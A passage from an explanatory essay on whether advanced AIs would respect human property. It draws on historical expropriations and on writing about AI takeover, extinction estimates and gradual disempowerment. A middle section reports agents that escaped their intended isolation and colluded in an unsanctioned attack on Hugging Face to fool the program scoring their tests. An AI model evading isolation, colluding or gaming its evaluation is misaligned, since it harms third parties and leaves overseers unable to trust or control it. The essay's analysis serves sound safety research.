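Assadi agreed that this was somewhat concerning. He suggested that AIs might police each other, since a thief threatens the system they all rely on. Whether AIs would protect people this way again depends on whether they see theft from people as a danger to themselves.

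Taxes could have the same effect as theft without breaking any rule. The woman with the plot needs 8 units a year and can earn 3 by working. Suppose AIs compete for her land and she can rent it out for 50 units a year. If the law taxes all land rents at 90%, she keeps 5, which with her wages is just enough to live on. At 95%, she keeps 2.5 and starves. The tax applies to everyone, but an AI that lives mainly on its wages loses little, and one that rents land from others may gain if the revenue pays for something it wants. Only AIs that expect to live on rents themselves would have a reason to oppose the tax.

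### Taking from producers: Russia and northern China

Assadi supports his argument with historical cases, which differ most importantly in who lost their property. Under War Communism, between 1918 and 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalized Russian industry without compensation, seized grain from peasants and tried to eliminate private trade. Assadi says in the AXRP interview that industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40%, and the combined population of Moscow and what is now St Petersburg by almost 60%.

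The civil war explains a large part of this collapse. For long periods, the Bolsheviks were cut off from Ukrainian grain, coal from the Donets basin and oil from Baku. Foreign powers blockaded them, the railways broke down, and output had already been falling in 1917, before most of the seizures. But requisitioning also did damage, because peasants who expected to lose their surplus sowed less. The two causes are hard to separate because the government ended requisitioning in 1921, just as most of the fighting stopped.

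The collapse supports the premise that a complex economy needs secure property. It is much weaker evidence that robbing idle owners is dangerous, because the Bolsheviks also robbed the people who grew the food and ran the factories. From 1921, the Bolsheviks let peasants sell their surplus and allowed small private businesses again. They did not return the landlords' estates or pay the holders of the old government's bonds. Output still recovered to roughly its pre-war level by the later 1920s.

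The recovery suggests that an economy can work again once productive people feel fairly safe, even if idle owners get nothing back. But the peasants' safety lasted only until 1929, when Stalin's government began forcing them into collective farms on a large scale, so Assadi could reasonably say that they should have worried sooner.

Assadi also cites the Mongols, who considered killing the population of northern China and turning its farmland into pasture. Yelü Chucai, a Khitan adviser, persuaded the ruler Ögedei to tax the population instead. Assadi attributes the story to *The Secret History of the Mongols*, but it comes from Chinese accounts of Yelü Chucai's life, whose writers had reason to flatter him. In the official history, he promises 500,000 ounces of silver a year, 80,000 bolts of silk and over 400,000 measures of grain.

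This is how Olson's stationary bandit reasons. The farmers survived because they would pay more in tax than their land would yield as pasture. Nobody in the story suggests that killing them would make Mongol herders afraid for their own animals.

Other conquerors also left some owners in place. Assadi notes that the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, and that the rulers of Hyderabad kept their lands under the British and lost them only in 1948. He explains that it was easier to run Mexico through a family whose authority people already accepted. Since that family was useful to the conquerors, its survival is weak evidence of what would happen to owners who aren't useful.

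### Taking from outsiders: the Cherokee and Tasmania

The Cherokee, whose land lay partly in Georgia, farmed with ploughs and adopted a written constitution in 1827. In 1832, the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their land. Georgia gave the land to white citizens by lottery anyway. In 1838, the army forced most of the remaining Cherokee to move west, and thousands died.

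Assadi thinks this was a mistake even from the government's point of view. President Jefferson's earlier policy was to encourage tribes to take up modern farming, which Assadi says might need only a tenth of their land, and to get the rest in a partly coerced sale. When the government broke its promises under President Jackson, it gave tribes further west good reason to fight instead of negotiate. Assadi blames racism and the government's failure to keep settlers out.

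Broken treaties plausibly made later wars more likely, but his argument needs a different kind of damage. Other tribes grew distrustful because they could see that they might be next. White landowners had no such worry, and went on buying, selling and borrowing against land, including land taken from the Cherokee. Anyone who gained a farm in Georgia could leave others to fight and pay for a war in the West.

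The Cherokee case also raises doubts about Assadi's expectation that people will be safer if they and AIs belong to the same property system from the start. The Cherokee had treaties, farms and a favourable ruling from the US Supreme Court, but none of this helped once the government refused to enforce the ruling. Even Jefferson's policy, which Assadi considers economically rational, would have taken most of their land.

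Assadi regards Tasmania as the most plausible case of rational, total expropriation. British colonists settled there from 1803 and increasingly wanted the land for sheep. Violence and disease killed most of the Aboriginal population within about 30 years. The colonial government then moved most of the known survivors to Flinders Island, where many more died. Aboriginal Tasmanians survive today, although Assadi wrongly calls them basically extinct. Many descend from women who lived with sealers on islands off the coast.

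He says Tasmania may not be a guide to AI because the gap in technology was enormous and the colonists and Aboriginal Tasmanians had never shared a property system. He also claims there was no Tasmanian authority to negotiate with, but in the early 1830s a government agent, George Augustus Robinson, negotiated with several Aboriginal groups and persuaded many people to leave their land.

The colonists don't seem to have become afraid for their own farms, and wool exports grew. This is what we would expect if Filan's objection is right. The colonists could see a clear difference between themselves and their victims, and each new sheep run made them richer.

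### Taking from a minority: England in 1290

By 1290, Jews had lived in England for two centuries, made written contracts and used royal courts to collect debts, so they were not outsiders in the same way. That July, Edward I ordered all of them, probably two or three thousand people, to leave the country by November. The Crown took their houses and the debts owed to them.

Jewish lenders had once been valuable to the Crown. By 1290, heavy taxes had ruined many of them, a law of 1275 had banned them from lending at interest, and the king was borrowing from Italian bankers. In terms of the replacement condition, they no longer brought the Crown much revenue, and it had a substitute.

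English landowners don't appear to have feared they were next. Parliament granted the king a large tax that year, partly in return for expelling the Jews. In the same month as the expulsion order, a new statute confirmed that free tenants could sell their land. The law had long treated Jews as belonging to the king in a way that Christians did not, so Christians could easily tell whose property was at risk.

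Edward did later seize other people's property. After war with France began in 1294, he took his Italian bankers' assets and some merchants' wool, and his demands for money caused a political crisis in 1297. The cost of the war is a simpler explanation for this than the idea that a ruler who robs one group will move on to others, though the seizures fit that idea too. Landowners and merchants could also resist, and the king had to promise not to levy such taxes again without consent. Jews could not live openly in England until the 1650s, and during that time English landowners did not lose their estates for the same reasons.

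The expulsion is a counterexample to the premise that no group's property can be taken without endangering everyone else's. It doesn't prove that AIs could take people's property without endangering their own. The English majority shared a religion and a legal status, which made it easier for them to trust each other. AIs made by rival companies for different purposes might have nothing comparable in common.

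### Whether giving AIs property would help

Assadi thinks that if people own all AIs and deny them rights, AIs that otherwise want different things could share an interest in ending that ownership. He points out that slave revolts have sometimes led to indiscriminate killing of free people, as in Haiti in 1804, when its ruler Dessalines ordered the massacre of the French. This is a separate reason to give AIs property, and it could hold even if robbing people would not make AIs fear for their own property.

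The proposal would also change what companies gain from building AIs. If AIs could keep their wages, a company would recover its costs only by building AIs that wanted to pay it back. Filan said that companies already have a strong reason to avoid a revolt. Assadi replied that a revolt endangers everyone, so the company that creates the risk bears only part of it. He compared this to the debate in Virginia's legislature after Nat Turner's slave revolt of 1831, where someone likened slaveholding to farming tigers. When an AI keeps its wages, however, the company that built it loses that money directly.

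Companies might stop building AIs if they couldn't make the AIs willing to pay them. Assadi accepts this and describes the proposal as a pause that takes effect only if alignment, meaning getting AIs to want what their makers intend, turns out to be hard. As a compromise, the law could give the maker a share of the AI's income. Filan objects that if a company can train an AI to hand over its wages, it can presumably also train the AI not to rob people, and then property rights add little protection. Assadi answers that later generations of AIs may drift from the values of the first ones, so people will eventually need another form of protection.

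He guesses, off the cuff, that the risk of human extinction or enslavement would be around 5% to 10% if AIs had property rights, and might be twice as high if they didn't. He attributes much of the risk that would remain with property rights to a single AI, or a tightly coordinated group, that quickly outgrows the rest of the economy.

Wages would also speed up the transfer of wealth from people to AIs. In the calculation above, this makes robbery less tempting, because AIs have less to gain and more to lose. But the added wealth also gives AIs the means to rob people. By the time people own only 1% of everything, their safety would depend on AIs believing that stealing from people puts AIs' own property at risk.

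## What follows for advanced AI

How a powerful agent treats people depends on whether it needs their work, whether they own things it wants, what it would lose by taking those things, and whether it has rivals. For AI, we can observe some of these conditions in 2026, but we can only guess at the ones that involve systems nobody has built.

### What AI systems need from people in 2026

People still do most of the work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) puts labour's share of American GDP at around 60%, and this has barely changed in over a century. People also build and run the power stations and chip factories that AI systems depend on, and an AI that killed people now would have nothing to replace them with.

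We can only guess how long this will last. Trammell, in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date for the full automation of labour was soon after 2100, but the survey predates much of the recent progress. Trammell also questions whether automation will ever be complete, because some goods are "human-intrinsic". A concert, for example, may need human performers even if robots can play just as well. But if only people care who performs, these jobs move money between people without giving AIs a reason to keep anyone alive.

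People also own nearly everything, including the computers that AIs run on, either directly or through companies and governments. So an AI that could rob them at little risk to itself would gain a lot, and Assadi's argument offers them little protection yet.

It is harder to judge how difficult it would be to take this property by force. AI agents have broken into companies' computer systems, but holding a farm or a factory against its owners is a different task. States still rely on human soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues expect states to automate this work as well, which would make seizure easier for whoever controls the machines.

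### Seven hundred agents in one attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then joined an unsanctioned attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the program that scored their tests worked, so that they could fool it.

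When the attack began, 533 agents were already established on the message board, and over 90% of them joined in. They recognized that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Some risked ruining their own tests by running experiments for the group, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. They did this without contracts or pay, though some agents pressed others to take part.

This is a problem for arguments that treat many AIs as many rivals. If copies with a common goal act together like this, 700 of them may count as one strong agent in the coalition model, in which case the number of copies does not protect people.

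The incident is weaker evidence about how AIs would divide stolen property. A way to fool the scorer would have helped every agent that had an impossible task, so these agents had little to fight over, unlike those in the coalition model. All the agents also came from one company, so the incident doesn't show whether rival companies' AIs would cooperate.

The agents didn't coordinate perfectly either. They duplicated work, sometimes fell into conflict, and found no general way to fool the scorer during the period studied. They also depended on computers they didn't control. A large share of their runs ended at about the same time, for reasons the investigators don't know, and the attack lost its main coordinators.

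The 1,200 agents were only those that had found and used the board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, so the figure of 700 out of 1,200 does not estimate how many AIs would join an attack if asked. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse, or how training had produced the behaviour. They also had to rely on often unreliable AI tools for much of the reading. One of the investigators later called the attack "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

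### Resources, threats and side effects

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives several arguments that an AI would kill everyone if it were strong enough to take everything and had no concern for people.

A powerful AI might kill people for resources. Living things contain energy, and Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning those on a square metre yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. Getting that energy early could help the AI's spacecraft reach galaxies before the expansion of the universe makes them unreachable. Richer sources of energy elsewhere would not protect people, because the AI could use those too. It would also have no reason to keep trading with people once it could turn their matter into a better trading partner.

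A superintelligent AI might also kill people to remove a threat. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be able to challenge the first. Soares thinks killing them would be easier than watching them forever. Carl Shulman, a researcher who replied to the essay, disagreed, arguing that an advanced AI could assign several superintelligent police to each person and that running them would take little energy compared with what people's own bodies use. If he is right, this motive matters mainly while the AI is still too weak to guard everyone.

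Finally, people might die as a side effect. If the AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, Earth would freeze even if the AI had no use for anything on it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks rapid industrial growth is more likely to kill people, by wrecking the climate.

Each danger calls for a different protection. People who could never build a rival AI would be less of a threat, but they would still freeze without sunlight. People who owned nothing useful might still look dangerous. The AI would have to change its plans to prevent deaths from side effects, so it matters how much it would lose by doing so.

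### The price of a little sunlight

Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that a superintelligence would not leave Earth alone just because the solar system is so large. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would give up that share of the energy by leaving a gap for Earth. The same share of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77. Arnault won't give someone $77 merely because he can afford it, and he won't pay $77 for a cookie that he can buy for less elsewhere.

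Yudkowsky also explains why he expects some AI to want all the sunlight. If an AI escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company that made it would consider it a failure and build another. Companies will keep building AIs that pursue difficult goals harder, because those AIs make more money.

Keeping people alive could take much less energy than lighting the whole planet. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. That is roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth, although growing food takes far more energy than the food contains. Yudkowsky argues that whether an AI supported people would depend on whether it cared about them, not on the size of the solar system.

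Commenters objected that Arnault does give money away. One put his donations at about 0.1% of his wealth, some two million times the share in the example. Another thought a request to keep something is easier to grant than a request for a gift. On the other side, one commenter imagined a later AI with many predecessors, each of which would want its own Earth if humanity got one.

In reply to Soares, Christiano argued that an AI would probably not be completely indifferent to people. He guesses that killing everyone would increase its resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. Most of the gain would come from saving time, since keeping Earth livable might slow the AI's growth by about a month. A trillionth of the world economy is about $100 a year, and most human societies would pay far more than that to protect the environment or avoid killing people they mostly don't care about.

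Christiano expects an AI's preferences to be messy enough that they could easily include slight concern for the civilization that built it. Other powerful beings might also reward it for sparing people. But when so little is at stake for the AI, a slight desire to get rid of people could also determine whether it spares them.

Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling people. He thinks it might then build improved versions of people instead of keeping the existing ones, just as people who wanted to preserve nature might redesign it so that wild animals suffered less.

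An AI would lose very little by sparing people only if it were patient and safe from rivals. With a yearly discount factor of 0.95, a month's delay would lose the AI about 0.4% of the value of its future, which is about four million times as much as a loss of one billionth. If the delay instead raised a rival's chance of taking everything by one percentage point, the AI's expected loss would be 1% of everything. Christiano therefore considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Soares doubts there would be long fights over resources, because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage.

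### Greenblatt's estimates

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research and one of the METR investigators, estimates how many people would die if AIs acting severely against their developers' intentions seized effectively all power. He guesses that about half of all people would die on average, and that the chance of human extinction would be about 25%.

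| Route to mass death | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| The AIs' industrial growth | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die, including extinction |
| AIs that want to kill people or change them drastically | 4% | 8% chance that many die |
| The takeover itself, if industry doesn't cause extinction | 5% | 25% of people die on average |

Industrial growth could kill everyone by boiling the oceans or using up the living world for energy and materials. Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would probably delay this growth by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AIs would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Keeping people only as digital copies of their brains might reduce the loss to nearer a trillionth. An AI that cared very little about people might still destroy the oceans and move people into shelters.

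Greenblatt puts the chance that an AI would care at least slightly about people at about 85%. He puts the chance that slight concern would not be enough at about 20%, since the AI might be impatient, be caught in a race with other AIs, or never get around to helping. Together these give roughly a 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that slight concern exists and is enough. He then reduces the risk a little further, because some AIs might care a lot about people or not want rapid growth.

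An AI's slight concern for people would protect them much less during the takeover, when killing people could decide whether the AI wins. A weaker AI may be more dangerous at this stage because it would find it harder to secure power without killing people. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people. But an AI that temporarily needed human allies would have a reason to kill fewer.

Greenblatt describes these as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. The 70% result depends heavily on his first guess, an 85% chance of slight concern. If that chance were 20%, the result would fall to 16%.

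One commenter argued that caring slightly about something doesn't mean spending a small share of one's resources on it. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of her budget on apples. An AI that had to choose between sparing Earth and gaining an extra galaxy might likewise take the galaxy every time.

Greenblatt replied that by slight concern he means being willing to give up between a trillionth and a billionth of one's resources. He agreed that an AI that cared only about how matter ends up would not spare people. But he considers a more ordinary kind of restraint plausible, since even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents recognized that the attack was unethical and joined anyway. That is a reason for caution about expecting such restraint,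 though breaking into computers is very different from killing people.

### Losing property without violence

People could also lose almost everything without any AI attacking or robbing them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that markets and governments serve people largely because they depend on people to work, pay taxes and fight. As machines take over these tasks, that dependence weakens, even if each AI does what its owner asks.

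In the milder outcome, people grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse one, AIs outbid them for land and energy, much as in Barnett's scenario, and companies stop making goods for customers with so little to spend.

States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of states funded by AI profits. The ruler of such a state would lose what Olson calls an "encompassing interest" in ordinary people's output, so he could tax away all their land and savings. Once people depended on government payments, he could also use those payments to reward loyalty.

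*How to Count AIs* (2026) is more hopeful about politics, because people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. But a commenter on *Give AIs a stake in the future*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, could find few if any groups that lost their economic power and kept their political power. The commenter's example, the European aristocracy, lost its political power slowly. British peers could veto most laws until 1911, long after industry had overtaken farming. Voters might also have decades to protect themselves, but AI could change the economy much faster than factories did.

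Ownership can also become diluted. Machines now need workers, so when owners buy more machines, wages tend to rise and the return on each machine falls. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would end this effect, and that nearly all income would then go to the owners of capital. About 25% of Americans have no wealth or negative wealth, and 42% owned no shares in 2022. The poorer half hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their homes, which are little use for making computers or robots.

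Richer investors also tend to save more and earn higher returns, partly because many fast-growing AI companies are closed to small investors. If most capital grew by 10% a year and one family's savings by 8%, the family's share of the total would fall by 60% in 50 years. The family would be richer than before, and nobody would have taken anything from it, but it might no longer be able to outbid others for land.

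Trammell and Patel expect that people who are already very rich when full automation arrives, or their heirs, will end up owning almost everything. Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that existing wealth is so secure. During the Industrial Revolution, factory owners started with much less than the great landowners but soon overtook them, because factories earned higher returns than land and were easier to expand. Owners of new kinds of capital could overtake today's shareholders in the same way.

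In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz goes further than Assadi and expects AIs with property rights to end up with all the capital, even if they respect human property. He also asks why anyone should expect today's property rights to last once owners claim galaxies. Fraud could hurt owners sooner. *Keeping capital is the challenge* warns that cheap, convincing fakes could make it harder for people to prove what they own or check that they are receiving their full income from it.

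Whole countries could lose ownership in the same way. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), foreigners come to own about 80% of a country's capital if AI suppliers have enough pricing power to collect a quarter of the country's output and the government does not tax this income. Taxing both digital services and payments sent abroad lowers foreign ownership to a little over 40%. Putting the revenue into a public investment fund helps bring ownership back into the country, but handing it out as rebates does not.

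Economists have proposed several ways to share income from capital. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, favour a tax-funded basic income. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) finds that a very high tax on capital income could spread that income widely even if a few people still owned the capital. But the payments would have to grow with capital income, and the owners would have reason to hide their wealth, move it abroad or lobby for slower increases in the payments. If capital income grew by 10% a year and the payments by 3%, the payments' share of capital income would fall to about a seventh of its original level in 30 years.

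People could also lose a basic income by borrowing against it. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* mentions that a government might restrict such loans. That would protect people from their creditors, but they would still depend on the government to keep paying.

### How the speed of AI progress changes the answer

AIs may eventually be able to do without human labour and to overpower people at little risk to themselves. If AIs can overpower people while they still need workers, they have reason to tax or enslave them. If AIs can do without workers first, people become less useful while they can still fight, vote and own property. In that case, models of bargaining and gradual disempowerment are better guides to what will happen.

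Rapid progress would bring these two points close together, and one AI might pass both before any rival did. People would then face a single strong agent that didn't need them. By Fearon's reasoning, such a rapid shift in power would also make an early attack more likely. But speed could also help people, because even less concern for them would be enough to save them. Christiano thinks that on MIRI's view of AI progress, which he finds implausible, keeping Earth livable would delay the AI by hours or days instead of a month.

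Slower progress gives rival AIs more time to develop, so coalitions, competing tax rates and fear of setting a precedent matter more. It also gives people more time to react. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. Voters who were losing their jobs might well interrupt it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies and states that hold back will lose to those that don't, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

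A slow transition could still end suddenly. Once AIs owned most of the capital and ran the police, they might be able to seize what people had left and lose little by doing so.

Estimates of the danger differ partly because they measure different things. Yudkowsky has said that superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill everyone, and Soares thinks every plausible future for humanity passes through something he would call death. Christiano thinks the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions is closer to 50% than to 99%. His figure and Greenblatt's both assume a takeover happens. If the chance of a takeover were 20%, Greenblatt's numbers would imply a 5% chance of extinction from a takeover and an expected death toll of about 10% of people.

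Assadi guesses that the chance of extinction or enslavement is 5% to 10% if AIs have property rights, which already allows for the chance that no takeover happens. Kulveit and colleagues give no figure, but the danger they describe doesn't require a takeover, so it would add to Greenblatt's estimate.
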